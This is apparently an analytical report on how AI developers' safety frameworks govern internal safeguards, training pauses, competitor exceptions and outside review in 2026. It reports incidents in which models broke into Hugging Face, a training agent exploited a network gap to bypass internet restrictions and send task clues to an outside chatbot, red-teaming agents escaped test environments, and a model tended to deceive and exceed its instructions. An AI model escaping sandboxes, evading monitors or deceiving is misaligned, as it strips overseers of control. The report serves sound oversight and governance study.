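OpenAI has gone beyond this written rule since the Hugging Face break-in. In November 2026, it said that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company has also built a "control room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Someone must first notice the problem and give that order. The control is part of the system that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own off switch.

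Anthropic's practice also seems to go further than its policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes a review before internal deployment, isolated environments, and classifiers that can block a model's actions. Both companies use automated monitoring for dangerous behaviour inside the company. But Anthropic's policy does not require the review. If Anthropic starts using a new model between two Risk Reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. In the next report, it must also explain how it decided to use the model and whether that decision still looks reasonable. Anthropic can meet both requirements after staff have started using the model.

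Anthropic is also testing a limit on one kind of internal use. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, staff will not use it for research on making its successors more capable. They can still use it for safety and security work once they have confirmed it is safe to use internally. The wait gives researchers time to study the new model before it influences the next one, but it is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.

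Outsiders have had little chance to check these internal safeguards. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that independent evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release. An evaluator who sees only the product can't tell whether a model has too much access to the company's code. GovAI recommends giving evaluators access similar to an employee's, so they can examine internal monitoring, AI agents' permissions, and the models' alignment.

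### How developers judge whether the safeguards are enough

A framework can require a fixed list of protections, a strong argument that the model is safe, or residual risk low enough for the company to accept. Most frameworks combine these standards, but each standard gives outsiders something different to check.

#### A fixed list

Anthropic's original policy was the clearest example, because it set specific controls for each AI Safety Level. Anthropic still uses the levels to describe its existing protections, but for future models it has abandoned the lists of controls, which it now calls "overly rigid". OpenAI's security practices for High models are the closest thing left to such a list. They include multi-factor authentication, strict limits on access and regular independent audits.

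A list is the easiest standard to verify. An auditor can check whether employees use multi-factor authentication without deciding how dangerous the model is, and the public can at least see what the company promised. But a company can complete the list and still be vulnerable to an attack that its writers didn't anticipate.

#### A strong argument

Anthropic now recommends that developers make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is low. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic based its argument about misaligned models on eight claims. One was that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic does not know about. Another was that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if a model did have such misalignment.

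Breaking the argument into claims lets readers find its weak points. Much depends on how unlikely the hidden misalignment is. Suppose the safeguards would work 60 percent of the time. If the chance of hidden misalignment is 1 percent, the chance that a model has it and the safeguards would fail is 0.4 percent. If the chance of hidden misalignment is 5 percent, the combined chance is 2 percent. Two readers who agree that hidden misalignment is unlikely could therefore differ fivefold in their estimates of the risk.

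According to thezvi, outside experts at METR questioned the methodology of an Anthropic Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low.

However, there is no agreed test of what makes an argument strong. Anthropic acknowledges that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. Readers also need to see the evidence, but Anthropic can redact sensitive parts of the public version.

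OpenAI is moving towards this standard for training. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI would like these documents to become full safety cases, but admits that it will be hard to match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

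#### An acceptable residual risk

In its two frameworks, OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and whether the remaining risk is "acceptable". Its Safety Advisory Group considers how capable the model is, what harm it could do, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk other companies' models already pose.

OpenAI has improved how it measures safeguards. It used to repeat its capability tests with the safeguards switched on, an approach it now calls "flawed". A model that refuses every dangerous question would do badly on such a test and look safe, even if a simple jailbreak could get it to answer. OpenAI now tests each safeguard directly, for example by having experts try to break it.

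This standard focuses on the danger that remains, which matters most, but OpenAI publishes no figure for how much risk is acceptable. An outsider can check whether OpenAI described its safeguards in a system card and may be able to find a jailbreak. Neither check can establish that OpenAI accepted too much risk, because OpenAI might consider the risk from that jailbreak acceptable.

Meta's 2025 standard has the same problem, since Meta decides when the risk has fallen to "moderate". Google DeepMind's 2025 frameworks required the company to write a safety case arguing that it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

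xAI's 2025 framework did contain a number. The company aimed for its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. An outsider could ask a model a set of dangerous questions and count the answers, though xAI could object that its own questions were different. The limit is also loose, because a single answer could be the one that an attacker needs.

OpenAI could make its standard easier to check without choosing a number. The Frontier Governance Framework requires OpenAI to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. If OpenAI published those conditions, outsiders could watch for them. For example, if OpenAI had approved a model on the assumption that it can't work alone for more than a few hours, anyone who showed otherwise would have a specific reason to ask OpenAI to reconsider.

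## When a model is held back, and what changes if competitors go ahead

If a developer's safeguards aren't good enough, it can stop training the model, delay the release, restrict who uses it, or decide that the benefits justify going ahead. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to stop. It now promises to delay only in narrow circumstances that depend on its competitors. OpenAI still has a rule that halts development of the most dangerous models, but it may relax its requirements if a rival goes ahead with weaker protection. Both companies slowed or paused work in 2026, though in most cases their frameworks did not clearly require it.

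### What stops when safeguards are missing

OpenAI has the bluntest rule. Its Preparedness Framework bars it from releasing a model at the High level until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the Critical level, it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

This rule is weaker than it looks because the word "specified" does not require OpenAI to publish the standard or get outside approval for it. Outsiders therefore can't tell when the halt should end. In 2025 AI Lab Watch observed that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

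Below that level, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group tries to recommend action that is "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which can mean releasing a model under different conditions instead of withholding it.

The table compares the rules. The entries for Meta and xAI come from their 2025 frameworks, and those for Google DeepMind and xAI rely on METR's December 2025 count of which frameworks contain conditions for halting.

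| Framework | Release without adequate safeguards | Training and development without them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | Withdraw the model if no substitute safeguard works | Pause if security is inadequate |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Delay promised in two scenarios, otherwise case by case | Same |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | No release at High or Critical | Halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified a standard |
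| Google DeepMind | Has conditions for halting | Has conditions for halting |
| Meta | No release at high | Stop at critical |
| xAI | Has conditions for halting, among procedures it "may utilize" | No conditions for halting |

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, still contained the company's public promise that it would neither train nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe until it had protections that kept the risk acceptable.

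Version 2.2 also laid out what would happen if a model needed ASL-3 protections that Anthropic could not provide immediately:

1. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve quicker substitutes that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers or moving the weights to an isolated network.
2. If no substitute was good enough, Anthropic would replace the public model with a weaker one. If the problem was protection against theft, it would delete the weights.
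3. Anthropic would monitor models still in training and pause any that became as capable as the unprotected one, until it had suitable security.

Anthropic would not have stopped training over inadequate protection against misuse by customers, because it considered security sufficient at that stage. It also expected that it would rarely have to withdraw a model or delete its weights.

This procedure was detailed, but it covered protections that Anthropic had already activated by May 2025. Anthropic had left the next levels largely undefined, so nobody could say exactly what shortfall would cause a future pause, even while the general promise was in force.

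The promise also had an exception for competitors. According to GovAI, version 1.0 let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2 widened the exception to cover any other developer that had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic could then lower its own requirements because it would be adding little to the danger. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

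Anthropic put this exception in a footnote. GovAI concludes that all the commitments were conditional in principle, but that Anthropic gave the impression its promise to pause was binding and did not correct people who thought so.

#### Version 3.0

In February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated the company's own plans from its advice to the industry. Anthropic unilaterally promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections and to publish Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals, but the more demanding protections for future models became recommendations.

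GovAI points out that this reverses the starting position. Anthropic used to start with strong requirements, which it could lower if competitors did not match them. It now starts with weaker requirements and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Version 3 moves away from implied promises to pause unilaterally, which Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, called its biggest change. One argument for the change is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to find that a model had crossed a threshold, because that finding could trigger very burdensome safeguards or even a pause.

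GovAI's researchers disliked the rewrite at first but became more positive. They reasoned that Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly and published more about its risks. They preferred the last option because using the exception would have encouraged Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot.

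The GovAI researchers still thought that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a famous promise attracts attention from the public and perhaps from regulators, and a real pause would have been convincing evidence that Anthropic took the danger seriously. They doubted that a Risk Report would have the same effect if Anthropic admitted in it that the risk was too high and released the model anyway. But they had never thought a pause likely, so losing the promise worried them less than it worried other critics.

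In April 2026, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it may consider pausing even when no written commitment requires it. In the current text, Anthropic goes further and says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances to make its models safer. The company was always free to pause, so this wording shows its attitude but does not commit it to pausing.

### When Anthropic would still delay

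Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them can require a delay, but only for a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Neither commitment would apply to a model that could help a team create a new pandemic weapon but could not automate AI research.

#### Anthropic in the lead

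Anthropic commits to a delay only if it has developed a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

The obligation to delay ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Suppose Anthropic is five months ahead of its nearest rival and needs eight months to secure its model. It would delay at first, but the lead would run out before the work was finished. Anthropic could then go ahead even though the security work was incomplete.

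#### Competitors have strong safety measures

If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection, delaying if necessary until it can.

Anthropic's obligation to delay a model to match its competitors' safeguards lapses if even one competitor has poor safeguards. If four competitors had excellent safeguards and a fifth had poor ones, Anthropic would not have to delay.

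#### A competitor finds a better safeguard

If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it. This applies to all its models, but the company has not promised to delay any of them while it catches up. GovAI thinks the commitment is valuable because it encourages companies to compete on safety.

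Appendix A doesn't cover what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies reach the research threshold at about the same time and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic would then have no specific obligation to delay, even though the danger might be greatest. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. A company that doesn't know what its rivals are doing internally would struggle to get "clear evidence" that it leads or "strong evidence" that they are all safe, and the commitments have no effect without that evidence.

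Anthropic must meet extra requirements if it goes ahead when the risk from the whole industry is high and a comparison with competitors plays a major role in its decision. Both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on its policy, must approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must also explain what it knows about competitors' models, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. It can redact parts of the public version, but readers should at least learn that it relied on the comparison.

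### What the other developers allow themselves

OpenAI added its exception for competitors in April 2025. It applies if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust its requirements for that type of risk, but only if it:

- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
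- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's exception is stricter than Anthropic's old one in one respect, because it doesn't apply when a rival is only about to cross a threshold. OpenAI must also stay more protective than the rival, which sets a minimum, but a low one if the rival is careless. For example, if someone released the weights of a model that could automate cyberattacks, users could remove most of its protections, and OpenAI could easily be more protective than that.

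OpenAI can also consider competitors without using the exception, because its Safety Advisory Group already weighs the risk from other companies' models. The framework does not require OpenAI to disclose how much weight it gave that risk. OpenAI could therefore approve weaker safeguards in an ordinary decision, and the public might never learn that a rival's behaviour was the deciding factor.

Google DeepMind may also consider rivals' models and safeguards before a release. Meta needs no exception for competitors, because a model that only matches a rival's would not "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. xAI promised little in 2025 about halting, so it had little need for an exception either.

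### Whether promises that depend on rivals bind anyone

Anthropic justifies these clauses by arguing that society cares about the total risk from AI, and one company controls only part of it. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. The careful one may also lose its influence over the industry and its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic conceded in February 2026 that this situation had "not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

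The argument has some merit. If five companies each create an independent 3 percent chance of catastrophe, the combined risk is 1 − 0.97^5, or about 14.1 percent. If one company gives up its business and nothing else changes, the risk falls only to about 11.5 percent.

But each of the five companies can truthfully say that most of the risk comes from the others, and if they all continue for that reason, the risk stays at 14.1 percent. That may be a reason for a company not to stop alone, but it doesn't make the outcome acceptable. The argument also depends on nothing else changing, whereas GovAI thinks a pause could have prompted others to act. The conclusion deserves careful examination because it suits a company that wants to keep selling its models.

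A promise conditional on rivals can work if everyone starts from a strong position, so critics would go too far in saying that it binds nobody. If five companies have good safeguards and each promises to keep them as long as the others do, none has grounds to weaken its safeguards while they all keep their word. OpenAI's exception is useful here because two companies that both used it could not push each other into weaker safeguards, since each would have to remain more protective than the other.

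The reply is much stronger when companies start with weak safeguards. If each promises to improve once all the others have, they can all keep their promises forever without improving. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy is closer to this arrangement, except that Anthropic maintains some protections regardless of what others do and promises to delay if it leads. The old policy had loopholes, but it required Anthropic to start with strong safeguards.

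Companies with no published framework, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are a problem for both arrangements. One capable model from such a company could give every developer whose framework includes an exception a reason to use that exception. GovAI also feared that other developers would treat Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in exchange.

A law that applied to everyone would solve this more directly. In March, GovAI argued that, by its own reasoning, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation, and that its efforts so far seemed to fall short. Anthropic has since called for federal legislation, which makes its argument more credible, but companies can weaken their safeguards before Congress acts.

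### What the law says about going ahead

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to a legal duty to stop. A signatory may go ahead with a covered model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must reduce those risks first, which may mean restricting or withholding the model.

Signatories such as Anthropic and OpenAI remain bound by this rule even if they change their voluntary policies. If Anthropic found a model's risks unacceptable under the criteria it gave the AI Office, a rival's lead would not make them acceptable. Since each company drafts its own criteria, Anthropic could try to write criteria that take competitors' models into account, but it would then have to defend them to the regulator.

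California requires only that a large developer follow its own published framework. Suppose a company promises in that framework to stop training if it can't protect the model's weights, and a rival then overtakes it. If the company keeps training without that protection while the promise is in force, it breaks the law. It can lawfully continue if it first deletes the promise and then publishes the revised framework, with its reasons, within 30 days.

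OpenAI's rule about halting development may have even less legal protection, because it appears in the voluntary Preparedness Framework. In its legal document, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with unacceptable residual risk. That promise would cover a premature release more clearly than a failure to halt training.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 and Anthropic delayed it once. Both acted more because of problems they had found in their own systems than because of a threshold in a framework.

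#### OpenAI in August

Immediately after its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped using frontier models in research systems where they could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each type of work separately before allowing it to resume. By 18 August it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was a significant amount of work on Astra.

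OpenAI used the time to isolate models more strictly and expand its monitoring. Staff are expected to pause an activity if the new system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. According to *Path to Astra*, the largest run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

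The Preparedness Framework gave OpenAI good reason to restrict Astra, but it isn't clear that OpenAI followed the framework's rule on halting development. The framework calls for extra safeguards during development for any model that has reached the Critical level or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. From 7 August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have halted all development of Astra by 1 September, when it confirmed the classification, and not resumed it until it had specified a Critical standard. Instead, it allowed training and evaluations to continue if they met its new security requirements.

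OpenAI could argue that those requirements were the standard. This defence is reasonable because the framework doesn't say where OpenAI has to write the standard down, but it also shows how easily the company can satisfy its strongest rule. The two-week pause went beyond the framework where it covered models not close to Critical. OpenAI said it wanted time to meet its own standards for monitoring, alignment and security.

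#### OpenAI in September

The next pause followed an incident on 20 September. An agent in training was supposed to find information using a stored copy of the web, with no live internet access. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the agent found a gap in the system that translates web addresses and used it to reach an outside chatbot. It tested the connection by asking about the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions, most containing clues from its task.

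The training run should have stopped automatically but did not. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further. It decided not to resume training the model involved.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying this was 11 days after the pause began. That count appears to start on the day of the incident, when OpenAI stopped only the affected run, so the wider pause was probably shorter.

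The tests suggest that the pause was worthwhile. OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its research systems, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their test environments and reach the live internet. OpenAI said it found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the flaws before training resumed, though this is the company's own account.

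The Preparedness Framework did not clearly require this pause either. If OpenAI finds evidence that its safeguards are not working, under the framework it should check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. The framework could have required more for a Critical model, because a failed safeguard may no longer reduce the risk enough for development to continue. OpenAI instead said it paused because its safety case for the training run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and the incident proved that assumption wrong. The safety case seems to have worked better here than a threshold, because it identified in advance a condition that would make the training unsafe.

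#### Anthropic in the autumn

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first stage of training its next model, by at least six weeks. Mathur reported that the company had moved the model to January.

Dario Amodei's reason was that alignment and security were not yet good enough, which resembles the promise Anthropic dropped in February. The current policy requires a delay in two scenarios, and his reason matches neither, because both depend on what competitors have developed and how safe they are. Anthropic seems to have used the freedom it spelled out in version 3.1.

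These delays are modest evidence against the fear that a company can't slow down unless its competitors do too. OpenAI stopped some of its most important training for two weeks and still released Astra shortly afterwards. But waiting several weeks sets a company back much less than waiting a year for security that may not yet exist, and Anthropic's argument is mainly about the longer kind of pause.

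### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI also withheld a model that it had planned to release in October. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, scored poorly on alignment tests. According to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, it was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task.

Reports differed on whether OpenAI had cancelled the model or postponed it. Jackson described the October release as scrapped, while Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, expected delays. On 18 November, OpenAI named GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding models back "when we need more time to meet our safety standards". OpenAI could therefore still release it later, perhaps after more training.

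The Preparedness Framework has no threshold for deception that would automatically block a release. But if a model is High or Critical in a tracked area and tends to undermine safeguards, OpenAI must show that the safeguards would still work. GPT-6.1 Astra probably fell under this rule, since its predecessor was Critical in cybersecurity. The framework made the release harder to justify but probably did not rule it out, since OpenAI might have satisfied the rule with closer monitoring or tighter limits on the model's access.

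Jackson thinks OpenAI deserves credit for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra but objects that a private company should not make that decision. OpenAI could have accepted the risk and released the model, and outsiders would have found little in its framework to prove it wrong.

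## Who decides, who checks, and what is published

Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI make the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. Specialists advise them and directors can intervene, but normally nobody outside the company has to agree. Outsiders' influence depends on what the company lets them inspect and publish. In autumn 2026, both companies began to let outsiders see more.

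### Who decides at each company

At Anthropic, internal experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The report and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is good enough and what happens to the models. The policy has no rule for disagreements between the two.

Anthropic's board of directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust usually learn of the decision afterwards, but they receive the internal criticism along with the report. They have to approve the report only when Anthropic relies heavily on a comparison with competitors' models. The Trust also has indirect influence, because Anthropic gave it the power to choose a majority of the directors.

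Anthropic's policy gives its Responsible Scaling Officer an unusually broad job. The officer approves decisions about models, interprets the policy's wording, checks major contracts against it, and receives complaints that someone has broken it. The officer and the chief executive propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The Trust can object but has no formal veto.

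OpenAI separates advice from decisions more explicitly. Under its Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI dissolved its preparedness team in July 2026, so it is less clear who now prepares the evidence the advisory group weighs.

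OpenAI's legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, gives a second board, that of OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversight of systemic risk in the EU. That company legally provides OpenAI's models there. OpenAI does not explain whether the Irish board could block a European release that the leadership in San Francisco had approved. The Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board receive material changes to the framework "for oversight", which does not seem to include a right to approve them.

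The other three developers gave less detail in their 2025 frameworks:

- Google DeepMind named three internal councils that might review its response to a dangerous capability, but not which of them would have the last word.
- Meta gave the decision to a "leadership group" without naming its members. The group could approve a release, ask for more testing or require more safeguards.
- xAI planned to make individual "risk owners" responsible for reducing particular dangers. It did not name a body that had to approve a release.

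| Developer | Who approves a release | Who can overrule that decision | Who changes the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No procedure stated; board and Trust must approve some Risk Reports | Board, after consulting the Trust |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Board | Legal department oversees changes to the Frontier Governance Framework |
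| Google DeepMind (2025) | One or more internal councils | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta (2025) | A leadership group | Not stated | Not stated |
| xAI (2025) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Leaders can overrule their safety advisers, and a chief executive who is worried about a rival's launch has strong reasons to find the advice too cautious. One argument for letting them do so is that somebody has to weigh the risks against the benefits and answer for the result, and advisers who specialise in biology or cybersecurity are not in a position to do that. Giving the advisers a veto might also backfire, because leaders would have more reason to appoint advisers who will agree with them.

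This reply works only if someone with power over the executives finds out when they ignore advice. Anthropic's rule about sharing internal criticism with the board and the Trust helps with this. But neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework requires the company to tell the public when its leaders reject their advisers' recommendation.

### What the Trust gained in version 3.2

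In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve or reject the reviewers the company chooses. The power to reject reviewers matters because the company could otherwise choose lenient ones. Anthropic also promised the Trust regular briefings.

The Trust did not use its power to request a review of the next report. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on his blog thezvi about the August report, that in the Trust's place he would at minimum request a review next time.

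### Roadmaps and Risk Reports

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The company calls them "public goals" rather than "hard commitments" and says it will grade its own progress. It also promises to try not to lower a goal just because it can't meet it.

The goals can be specific. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal for finding jailbreaks, with a target date of 1 January 2027. It said it had "moderate confidence" of succeeding and explained how it would measure success. After completing or changing a goal, it keeps the original wording in an archive, so readers can see whether it made the goal easier. They still have to trust Anthropic's judgement that it met the goal, since the company ran the comparison itself. GovAI thinks the Roadmap and the Risk Reports are valuable for transparency but notes that both rely largely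 on self-reporting.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models' capabilities and safeguards. The company must also estimate the remaining risk from each danger, explain whether the benefits justify it, and disclose where its practices have departed from those described in the previous report. It must also acknowledge every redaction in the public version.

#### The August 2026 report

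Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August. The report is 186 pages long, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary. Anthropic raised its rating of the danger from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating for automated research at "low" but with less confidence, because models now did so well on its best tests that it could learn little from the results.

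Anthropic also disclosed in the report that it had discovered a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and it revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The disclosure is evidence that Anthropic uses these reports to admit mistakes. But Anthropic had been rating this risk without knowing that part of its protection was missing, and a reader of the public version could not have noticed either.

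According to its contents list, the report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Claude was checking whether models like itself were safe, though a model may well spot errors in a long argument. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

### When outside review is compulsory

Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report if the report both covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and has redactions so significant that readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions. Any one of the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can decide that the redactions are that significant.

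A heavily redacted report on weaker models therefore needs no outside review. A report on the strongest models also needs none if Anthropic publishes nearly all of it, because outsiders can then judge it.

The review works as follows:

1. Anthropic chooses reviewers who know how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people involved can't have one or be close to anyone who works there. The Trust must approve the choice.
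2. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust. It can remove only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights.
3. It asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They assess the evidence and the reasoning, and whether the public redactions were justified.

The reviewers must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise criticise Anthropic freely. However, under this timetable, they may finish after the executives have decided.

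#### The threshold that Anthropic says it has met

These rules became more important on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic stated in a filing with the US financial regulator that it had met its threshold for AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, in the system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that the model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

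The two statements are compatible, but together they create a loophole. An outside review is required only if the report covers a *model* that has crossed the threshold. Anthropic could argue that none of its current models has, and publish a heavily redacted report without the review. Its next report is due by mid-February 2027.

The policy can also be read more strictly, because the threshold is met when Anthropic observes "or expects" a doubling in the rate of progress, and Anthropic intended the threshold to match the definition of the models that need review. The Trust could also request a review itself, in which case it would not matter which reading is right.

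### What METR's reviews found

Anthropic has had parts of its Risk Reports reviewed even when its policy did not require it. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic claimed that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR examined the claim and concluded, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that the report did not adequately support it.

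The criticism seems to have had some effect. In May, METR (2026) published the original review and an updated version, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the update anticipated.

The next review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was more favourable. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what they called Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly twelve weeks after the report came out and five days before the filing. A review that takes this long can improve the next report but can do little to change decisions about the models it covers.

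On the same day, METR published a broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had given METR internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and let it interview researchers. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

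Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to develop AI faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. This is a reasonable defence, but outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic wanted to limit those risks and how much it wanted to protect its business. For now, they have to trust METR rather than Anthropic alone.

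### Three kinds of outside check

Companies often describe different kinds of outside scrutiny as if they were interchangeable. The table separates them by the question each is meant to answer.

| Check | Question | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | What can the model do, and how does it tend to behave? | Outside experts try to get dangerous help from a model before its release | Dangers that arise earlier, while staff are training or using the model |
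| Reviewing a risk argument | Does the evidence support the company's conclusion? | METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Evidence that the company did not share |
| Auditing procedures | Did the company do what it promised or what the law requires? | The yearly audit in Illinois | Whether the promises were good enough |

A good result on one check is weak evidence about the others. A company could follow every procedure and still draw the wrong conclusion from its tests. It could also argue convincingly that its models are safe while regularly missing its own deadlines.

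Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how the company handles a model, for example whether its monitoring covers every internal use. Apollo Research was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. The argument is still persuasive, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal evaluation.

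### The Illinois audit

The yearly audit that Illinois will require from 2028 would work like this for Alder, the invented large developer:

1. Alder hires an independent auditor.
2. The auditor compares what Alder did with its framework and with its duties to publish. To do this properly, the auditor would need to see the unredacted framework, test records and notes of decisions, because Alder's public documents would only show what it claimed to have done.
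3. The auditor writes a report on whether Alder complied.
4. The state receives a redacted copy of the report. The public can also read a redacted copy, along with a summary.

Suppose Alder's framework requires an outside laboratory to test each model for biological weapons risks before release. The auditor finds the laboratory's contract and a report dated a week before the launch, and concludes that Alder complied. That conclusion would be correct even if the laboratory had asked only easy questions or Alder had released the model despite a worrying result, unless the framework ruled those things out.

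Legislators had a practical reason to limit the audit to procedure. Auditors can usually establish whether a test took place, but experts don't agree on how safe a model has to be. A procedural audit can still reveal that a company ignores its published framework, which outsiders may have no other way to discover. Auditors will find much less if the framework is vague.

#### Anthropic's own yearly review

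Anthropic promises to commission a third-party review of its voluntary policy about once a year. The review covers only whether the company followed its main procedures and excludes "substantive outcomes".

This review is weaker than the Illinois audit in two respects. Anthropic does not promise in the policy to publish the result, and it applies its strict conflict-of-interest rules to reviewers of Risk Reports but not to this reviewer. But the review covers promises that appear only in the voluntary policy, which an Illinois auditor may have no reason to examine.

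### Evaluators inside the companies

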